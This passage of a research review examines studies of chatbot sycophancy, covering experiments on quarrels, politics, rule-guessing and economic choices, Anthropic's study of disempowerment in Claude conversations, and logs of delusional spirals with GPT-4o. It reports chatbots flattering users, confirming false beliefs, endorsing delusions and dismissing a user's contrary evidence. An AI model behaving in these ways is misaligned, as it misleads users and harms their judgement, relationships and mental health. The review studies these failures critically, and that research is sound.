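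Sycophancy doesn't require praise either. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly count arguments, so they treat a chatbot as sycophantic if it favours points that support the option a user already prefers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a sycophantic source as one that picks examples to fit the user's theory.

Calling a chatbot sycophantic usually implies that its agreement was unwarranted, but researchers often cannot check this. When a user describes a real quarrel, for example, neither the chatbot nor the researchers have heard the other side.

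Experimenters usually make a chatbot sycophantic by giving an ordinary model hidden instructions. A neutral chatbot for comparison can be harder to make, because ordinary models already lean towards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made one by passing each reply through a language model a second time to remove any remaining validation.

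### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally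 unacceptable" (Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint).

People who got the approving version differed from those who got the disapproving one as follows:

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

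Participants answered on seven-point scales, and for real conflicts the differences were about one point and half a point. Repair meant apologising, acting to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

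These figures measure the difference between the effects of a sycophantic chatbot and a critical one. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his sister would end up one point surer of himself after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the critical one. That difference could arise because the flattery raised his opinion of his own conduct or because the criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, so the critical chatbot was the unusual one.

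Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that much of the earlier gap came from the criticism. If so, the main harm of flattery in a quarrel is the loss of an apology that an honest adviser might have prompted.

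### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Participants first said how far they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

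The one-sided facts in sycophantic replies drove the change in attitudes, while the validation drove people's enjoyment. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but probably just as influential. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on flood barriers, warmth likewise did not make the assistant more persuasive.

The shifts in attitude came from chatbots that the researchers had made especially agreeable or disagreeable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the same research had no effect on political attitudes.

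### Guessing a rule

Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence, and a chatbot then showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "even numbers rising by two", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the actual rule.

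| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fits the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using an ordinary OpenAI model with no instructions about which sequences to show found the rule about as rarely as people using one with instructions to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so praise was probably not the main problem.

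Batista and Griffiths explain the result by describing a user who reasons correctly but assumes that the examples are impartial, much like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Suppose 100 such people think the rule is either "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers", each is 80% sure of the first, and one in ten random even sequences rises by two. Each person states a rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so 80 state the first rule, which is wrong, and 20 state the second, which is right.

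An impartial chatbot would show all 100 people random even sequences, and 90 of them would see at once that the wrong rule is wrong. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws a sequence from whichever rule the person stated. All 80 people who stated the wrong rule see a sequence that rises by two, and so do two of the other 20. By Bayes' rule, these 82 people are now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%, sure of the wrong rule. The remaining 18 know that it is wrong. The average belief in the wrong rule is 0.82 × 98%, which is still 80%, so the group has learned nothing on average even though everybody is now nearly certain.

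The experiment compares an ordinary chatbot to better evidence rather than to no chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot left people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. Participants also had little chance to resist, because the chatbot supplied the sequences. In Wason's original task, people could propose their own.

### Three weeks of conversations

The longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. Participants either talked about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or took part without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, so that easy agreement could be harmful.

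People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group this gap was 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to feel understood by a friend, relative or partner than those who had talked to a neutral one.

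The drop of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the study's four main outcomes did not differ detectably between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. The last result seems to conflict with the finding of Rathje and colleagues. The fourth outcome did differ. People's preference for asking friends and family for advice, rather than the chatbot, was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group.

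Users could hardly consent to an effect like this in advance. Someone may knowingly choose a comforting chatbot for the evening without suspecting that it will make her friendships seem to take more effort.

### Thirty decisions and a control group

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that economists often study. For instance, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and shares, or decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice, either without a chatbot or after talking to one for about three minutes. One chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The other had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

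Even the first chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. The figures for the second chatbot were 59 points and 77%.

To measure the effect on decisions, they compared people who leaned in opposite directions:

Divergence = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

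Without a chatbot, divergence was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, to about 0.81, so people who disagreed at the start ended up closer together. With the more sycophantic chatbot, divergence was about 1.00, which is not significantly different from the result without a chatbot. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the convergence but did not drive people apart.

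With the ordinary chatbot, the gap between choices narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap widened by an at least marginally significant amount in one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push choices apart. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

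Some of the convergence is an artefact of three tasks that asked for a yes-or-no decision. When nearly everyone on one side starts out choosing the same option, any change can only bring the two sides closer. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran the analysis using people's certainty instead of their choice on those three tasks, and the overall convergence was 0.13.

Convergence isn't a sign that users consented to being steered, either. There is no correct amount to give to a stranger, and a chatbot that moves everyone's choices towards the middle is influencing those choices, just as one that moves them apart is.

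### Whether users discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to flatter them and correct for it. In their model, the chatbot has some information about the best choice and shifts its advice by an amount β towards the user's leaning. The user expects a shift of *b* and subtracts it. She then gives the corrected advice a weight *w* and her own opinion a weight of 1 − *w*. For two users with opposite leanings, this gives:

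Change in divergence = *w* × [2(β − *b*) − initial gap]

Suppose two people are deciding what percentage of their savings to put into shares. One leans towards 60 and the other towards 40. The chatbot's information points to 50, and *w* is 0.4.

| Slant (β) | Slant the users expect (*b*) | Advice to each | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55 and 45 | 56 and 44 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 55 and 45 | 58 and 42 | 16 |
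| 15 | 5 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 | 20 |

When two users expect exactly the slant they get, the flattery has no effect and both move towards the chatbot's real information. If the chatbot flatters them more than they expect, they stay where they began, which is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic version. As further support, Conlon and Schwardmann note that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than others, as they would if experience had taught them how much chatbots flatter.

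The middle row of the table is a problem for this account, because those users take the flattery at face value and their choices still converge. This happens because the slant is smaller than half the distance between them. Convergence therefore shows that the chatbot told people something useful, but not that anyone discounted the flattery. Weekly users might have converged more just because they trust chatbots more, which would mean a higher *w*. They did rate the conversations as considerably more useful than other participants.

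Other experiments offer some direct evidence that users don't discount flattery. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Batista and Griffiths' participants grew more confident after seeing examples that told them almost nothing new. People who call a flattering chatbot unbiased probably aren't discounting its flattery much, although it is possible to discount flattery without being able to describe it, as people do with a kind friend's opinion of their cooking.

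Researchers could settle this with a fairly simple experiment in which they accurately tell a random half of users how slanted the chatbot is, for example that about 62 of every 100 arguments it raises will favour their side. Users who already expected that slant should choose as they would have anyway. Those who took the advice at face value should move away from their original leaning, from 58 and 42 to 56 and 44 in the example. The disclosure needs a specific figure because a vague warning might make people correct too much or ignore the chatbot altogether. If the disclosure did not change users' choices, there would be good reason to think that ordinary users know about the influence in the sense that consent requires.

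### Why the studies clash

The studies' different comparison groups probably explain most of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with impartial evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with no advice. An agreeable chatbot could easily be better than no advice and worse than honest advice, so all three results could be right.

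Two studies with several comparison groups support this reading, since the chatbot that pushed back stood out in both. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" one and two sycophantic ones. Participants lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

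The studies also measured different things. Cheng and Rathje's teams asked about convictions and intentions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, many of them for real money. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the best choice was on the side they first favoured, and the chatbot produced no significant convergence in these answers (0.05 standard deviations). People can evidently change what they do without becoming much less convinced of their original view. The reverse may happen in a quarrel, where someone can feel entirely in the right and still apologise to keep the peace.

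A chatbot discussing an investment or a tax bill is given the whole problem and often has information the user lacks. In a personal conflict, nearly all its information comes from the user. The man's chatbot has only his account of what his sister said, so it has little independent information that could moderate his view. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but giving away part of $3 is a poor proxy for deciding whether you have wronged your sister. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity.

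Exaggerated sycophancy in the chatbots tested explains less of the results than one might expect. It does seem to matter in the politics experiments, where standard models had no effect. But Batista and Griffiths got their worst result from an ordinary model, and the sycophantic chatbot in the conflict experiments was no more approving than commercial products. The ordinary chatbot in the 30 tasks was not unusually restrained either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and about three-quarters of them were less sycophantic than that chatbot.

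An experiment that could decide between the two camps would use real conflicts and record each person's opinion at the start. Some participants would discuss their conflict with an ordinary chatbot, some with a neutral one and some with a critical one. Others would spend the same time writing about it alone, since going over a quarrel may itself change how people see it. The researchers would measure both conviction and behaviour, such as whether people had apologised a week later. If the ordinary chatbot left people more convinced and less likely to apologise than writing alone did, Cheng and colleagues' warning would hold for everyday use. If only the critical chatbot's group differed, the harm would be that the ordinary chatbot missed a chance to correct people. If people who began by blaming themselves and people who began by blaming the other person ended up closer in opinion, the result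 from the 30 tasks would extend to quarrels.

### What a preference for agreement shows

People like chatbots that agree with them, but they don't always prefer the most sycophantic one. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the ordinary chatbot scored highest on satisfaction and trust. Its lead over the sycophantic versions was not significant, but the objective chatbot scored clearly lower.

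Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference was only marginally significant. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter users about as much as users want.

People can knowingly choose flattery. After a bad day, a user might open a chatbot for the same reason she would ring a friend who always takes her side. But she might instead believe that the chatbot's agreement is an impartial judgement. Or she might half know that it is flattery, enjoy it anyway, and wish on reflection that she had asked somebody more honest.

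All three users would rate the replies highly, report trust and say they would come back, so the 9% advantage in quality does not show which of them is typical. Users also liked some of the real conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially disempowering, but that does not show which kind of user is typical either.

Asking users whether a chatbot is objective helps identify those who mistakenly believe it is. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic and critical chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. In their second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Together with the perceptions of bias in the political experiments, these results make this mistaken belief the best-supported explanation for users' responses in the experiments on quarrels and politics. Telling people that they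 are dealing with a machine doesn't correct the belief. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, participants rated the supposed AI's advice lower, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

The reasons people give for choosing a chatbot point towards comfort instead. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, people who picked the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some users, having tried all three versions, apparently noticed the difference and preferred to feel understood.

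They may not have wanted this from a chatbot to begin with. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated emotional support and validation as much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. People may accept comfort they wouldn't endorse, or they may just have enjoyed it more than they expected.

No measure in these studies cleanly separates informed choice from comfort that the user would later reject. Cheng and colleagues told everyone in the live chat study whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, but only after asking whether they would use it again. Asking again afterwards would have shown how many people still wanted the flattering chatbot once they knew it had been set to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann came close in another way, by letting people choose a chatbot for a later conversation and occasionally acting on the choice. A choice made ahead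 of time is less likely to reflect a momentary impulse, but they didn't tell participants which chatbot was more flattering.

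## Records of real conversations with chatbots

Participants in the sycophancy experiments talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Logs of ordinary use show what people ask for when nobody has set them a task, and they include crises that no experimenter could ethically stage. But researchers who study logs can't vary the chatbot's replies, and they usually know nothing about a user except what she typed.

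In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only grades and summaries.

### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't believe that. Or she might understand the situation but submit a public comment,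 written by the chatbot, that doesn't express her view.

The definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she can do. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered, but the person who submitted the wrong comment is, even though she could have written a better one herself.

Transcripts rarely reveal anyone's deeper values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. A doctor has this potential too, because she controls a patient's treatment and much of what he understands about his illness, but it does no harm if she acts in his interest. The study looked for three kinds:

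- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming that a neighbour is spying on him through the television.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether he is a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on his values, such as what to write to his wife.

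Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, graded each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, depending on how often the pattern occurred, how much was at stake and how confident the chatbot sounded. For example, asking three times whether one is a good person after small social slips rates as mild, while asking more than forty times rates as severe. The model was also instructed to consider whose values the advice relied on. Telling a user to take a job because he said he values stability counts only towards action distortion. Telling him to take it because it pays more also counts towards value judgment distortion, unless he has said that pay is his priority.

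Opus graded four "amplifying factors" on the same scale: authority projection (placing the chatbot's judgement above one's own), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues expected these factors to accompany disempowerment, though they aren't disempowerment in themselves.

### Classification and rates

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests to debug code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Opus then graded the remaining 110,233 conversations, 7.35% of the original set, and described the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

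Anthropic's own account of the study includes these approximate rates across all 1.5 million conversations:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

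The other three factors were rarer. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependency in 1 in 2,500 and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. The risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up some 40% of all use. Anthropic's description of the chart behind these topic figures gives a rate closer to 9.5% for relationships.

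To validate the grades, a human labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that graded everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check, Haiku's screening removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale.

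Severe cases are so rare that small grading errors could greatly distort their estimated rate. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly graded 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. The contrast between relationships and software is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error.

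### Potential and actual harm

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had become "actualised". For beliefs, the user had to express a new or stronger belief in something false, act on it, or regret having believed it. For values and actions, the user had to follow the chatbot's lead and then express regret or say the result didn't reflect their own judgement.

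Actualised reality distortion appeared in roughly 720 conversations (0.048% of the total), about a tenth as many as had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Actualised action distortion appeared in roughly 270 (0.018%), about a fiftieth as many as had moderate or severe action distortion potential. Opus found no actualised value judgment distortion.

In the published summary, the regretted actions are messages that Claude drafted or coached and that users sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Afterwards the users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model chose these phrases to illustrate each group, so they may not be anyone's exact words. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" let the chatbot write for her and sent the message herself, but later found that she didn't endorse what it wrote.

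Regret is an imperfect sign of this, because people also regret things that turn out badly. Many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and the senders might have felt the same words were their own if the reply had been kind. Opus's instructions exclude independent choices that merely went wrong, but one of their qualifying examples seems to describe a bad outcome too: a user's family is upset because she said what the chatbot suggested.

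Sharma and colleagues call the actualised figures a likely lower bound. A person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot, and a person who has acquired a false belief usually doesn't know it. In the summary of actualised reality distortion, most users kept their false beliefs. This is a good argument that the count misses many cases, but a less persuasive one about harm that Claude caused, since some of those users might have reached the same belief without it. The researchers had also checked the classifiers for actualised cases against only a handful of positive examples.

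### Verdicts and scripts on request

The man who kept asking a chatbot about the quarrel with his sister behaved much like the users in this data. When a chatbot could distort users' value judgments, they nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". In the conversations about actions, they asked what to say, accepted the script and came back for the next step. People at risk of false beliefs typically brought a theory, sought confirmation and built on it, so those conversations tended to escalate. Users rarely pushed back, though they did so somewhat more often when the chatbot was directing their actions.

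Anthropic concludes that users are "not being passively manipulated" and that the problem comes from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges. The claim about manipulation has some support, since these users raised the subject themselves and Claude, unlike the agents with hidden incentives in earlier experiments, had no sponsor's product to promote. But under Klenk's definition, a chatbot that agreed only because agreement had earned approval in training would still be manipulative.

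The rarity of pushback is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method partly causes it. The screening instructions list pushback among the signs of healthy use that justify removing a conversation, and the grading instructions count it as a reason for a lower grade. The method also selects for users who ask for verdicts, since value judgment distortion potential is defined by users handing over their judgements. The finding that users in the false beliefs category were mostly seeking validation is more informative, because that category depends mainly on what the chatbot asserts.

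Another problem is that the study counted behaviour by having Opus code group summaries rather than individual conversations. The 141 summaries covered 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe value judgment distortion potential, and a summary of fifty conversations could easily omit a few users who objected. To find out how often people resist, researchers would have to examine every conversation in which the chatbot offered a doubtful verdict and count what users did next.

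Even a clear request doesn't establish that the choice was free. One summary describes users who repeatedly ask for the same reassurance, sometimes after promising to stop, and who write "I can't help it". Another covers people for whom Claude was the only or main emotional outlet. About half of them called this a problem but kept using it. These users knew about the influence and evidently didn't endorse it, so their continued use is poor evidence of consent.

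Both disempowerment potential and its actualisation were generally more common when each amplifying factor was more severe. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to actualised harm. Part of the link between the amplifying factors and disempowerment potential comes from overlapping definitions. For example, a user who says he trusts the chatbot's judgement more than his own meets a criterion for severe value judgment distortion potential and is also projecting authority. Vulnerability overlaps less, and it is directly relevant to consent because people in an acute crisis may be less competent to decide how much to hand over to a chatbot.

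### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when distortion of value judgments or actions had actually occurred.

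The definitions produce much of this pattern, though people may also like the influence until they discover what it did. Opus could count a regretted action only if the user had expressed regret or something close to it, and users who tell a chatbot that it ruined their relationship seldom give it a thumbs up. For false beliefs, one of the qualifying statements is a user thanking the chatbot for opening his eyes. Still, the ratings show that users' approval can't protect them from errors they haven't noticed.

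The higher ratings for potential have fewer such problems, and Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic area. But they don't know how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. Many of the conversations also lasted dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and users who disliked that kind of help had probably left by then.

In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Another possible explanation is that as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about those, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

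### What training rewards

Developers have often trained chatbots with a preference model, software that learns from human judgements to predict which replies people will prefer. If people prefer disempowering replies, training with the preference model could make the chatbot produce more of them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had language models write 3,600 conversations in which a user asks for a verdict or instructions, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

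The researchers had a preference model choose the best of *N* replies, so its preferences had more influence when *N* was larger. They compared a standard model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, with two artificial ones that always avoided or always chose disempowering replies when they could. Suppose half the replies to a prompt are disempowering and *N* is 4. The model that avoids disempowering replies picks one only if all four are disempowering, which happens 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. The model that prefers them picks one 94% of the time, and a model indifferent to disempowerment picks one 50% of the time.

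The standard model behaved much like an indifferent one, in that more selection did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. This is more encouraging than the thumbs data, but it also means such training wouldn't remove the behaviour.

If a user asked the chatbot to make a value judgement for them, the test's grader would typically count a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a question about the user's own values or a request for consent. This makes the test awkward for studying consent, because a direct answer would typically count as disempowering even if the user had thought about it and wanted one. The grader was also noisy, and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

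### A flaw in feedback or a wish to defer

Sharma and colleagues give two possible explanations for the ratings and the preference-model test results. Training on short-term preferences may be flawed, because people approve of replies they would later reject. Or the results may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", in which case a chatbot that kept returning decisions to its users would go against what they want.

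The regretted messages favour the first reading, but there are few of them, and Opus selected them because the users regretted them. People's persistence in asking for verdicts gives some support to the second reading, but users who couldn't stop asking would also have been persistent. Both readings could be true of the same person. For example, a woman may sincerely want someone else to word a difficult message to her brother and still dislike the message she sends.

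The readings imply different results when people learn more. If users have a robust wish to defer, their ratings should hold up after a week's delay and an explanation of how the chatbot reached its verdict. If the ratings fell sharply, the problem would be that users were asked too early. Anthropic already collects the early ratings, so it could test this with little extra effort by asking a random sample of the same users to rate again.

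### Logs from delusional spirals

Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations at random, so they saw little of the worst cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) focused on them in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat histories of 19 people, some directly and some through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

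The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or platonic bonds, mental health, and self-harm or violence. The team then used a Google language model to check each message against the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. Per user, an average of 65% of chatbot messages contained positive affirmation, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots in 29.4% of theirs.

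These rates are probably too high. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, the model applied the code being tested to 49, while a majority of the human coders applied it to only 25. Agreement was fairly good for positive affirmation but poor for grand significance, where humans confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages the model had flagged. The sycophancy category also includes messages that only summarise what the user said. Moore and colleagues had no logs from people who came to no harm, so they could not tell whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

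The individual histories often reveal more about consent than the percentages do. One person resisted sensibly, showing the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Another user began by writing a screenplay and came to love a character the chatbot was playing. That user had asked for fiction, but it would be a stretch to say the request covered what followed.

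After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages at the same relative point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

### Who led whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that later messages will do so as well. The effect starts at a strength β and fades with a half-life of *h* turns:

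Influence left after *t* turns = β × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The effects of successive messages add up. This gives four paths, with the last column showing the average accumulated influence over all the conversations:

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns (*h*) | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
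| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot starts out more than four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades quickly and becomes the weaker of the two after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence is the chatbot's on itself, which averages 1.09 and corresponds to roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

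The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, had no tendency to stick to its earlier replies. If the finding holds, reducing flattery would solve only part of the problem. Chatbots would also need to be able to retract bad answers, which Mehta and colleagues recommend testing.

Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit the logs significantly worse, which is evidence that the chatbots didn't only echo users. But with about 390,000 messages, even a modest improvement in fit would be statistically significant, and prediction doesn't prove cause. For example, a long conversation about time travel will produce delusional messages from both sides for as long as it lasts, whichever side is keeping it going. An experiment would settle whether the chatbots influenced users, but trying to induce delusions would be unethical. It also isn't clear how the chatbots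 should have replied, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work.

### Inferring consent from a transcript

When a user asks a chatbot for a verdict, her request is evidence that she chose to hear its opinion. Most experiments can't provide this evidence because the researcher decides when the chatbot gives one. But the request doesn't show how much weight she meant to give the answer. She may have asked a friend the same question that evening and followed the friend's advice.

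Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, which hides earlier decisions, such as the bookkeeper's choice to trust the chatbot for small clients. This method can also miss persistence, because the man with the quarrel could rephrase his question four times in four separate chats and look like four people who each asked once, rather than one person who kept asking. The logs of the 19 users are better here because some cover more than two years, but they come from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families.

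A chat log contains only the reply the chatbot gave, so researchers can't tell from it whether a more candid answer would have changed the user's mind, sent her to another chatbot or relieved her. Anthropic could find out for mild cases by randomly varying how readily Claude gives verdicts and telling users that it is doing so.

Occasionally a log records someone deciding what to do after discovering the influence. One of Moore and colleagues' participants told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied without knowing it, but that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". The participant chose to stay, knowing that the chatbot had been unreliable, which is closer to endorsement than any thumbs up. But the participant stayed out of loyalty to a friend, and the belief that the chatbot was a friend may itself have come from the conversations.

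## Field studies of recommendation feeds

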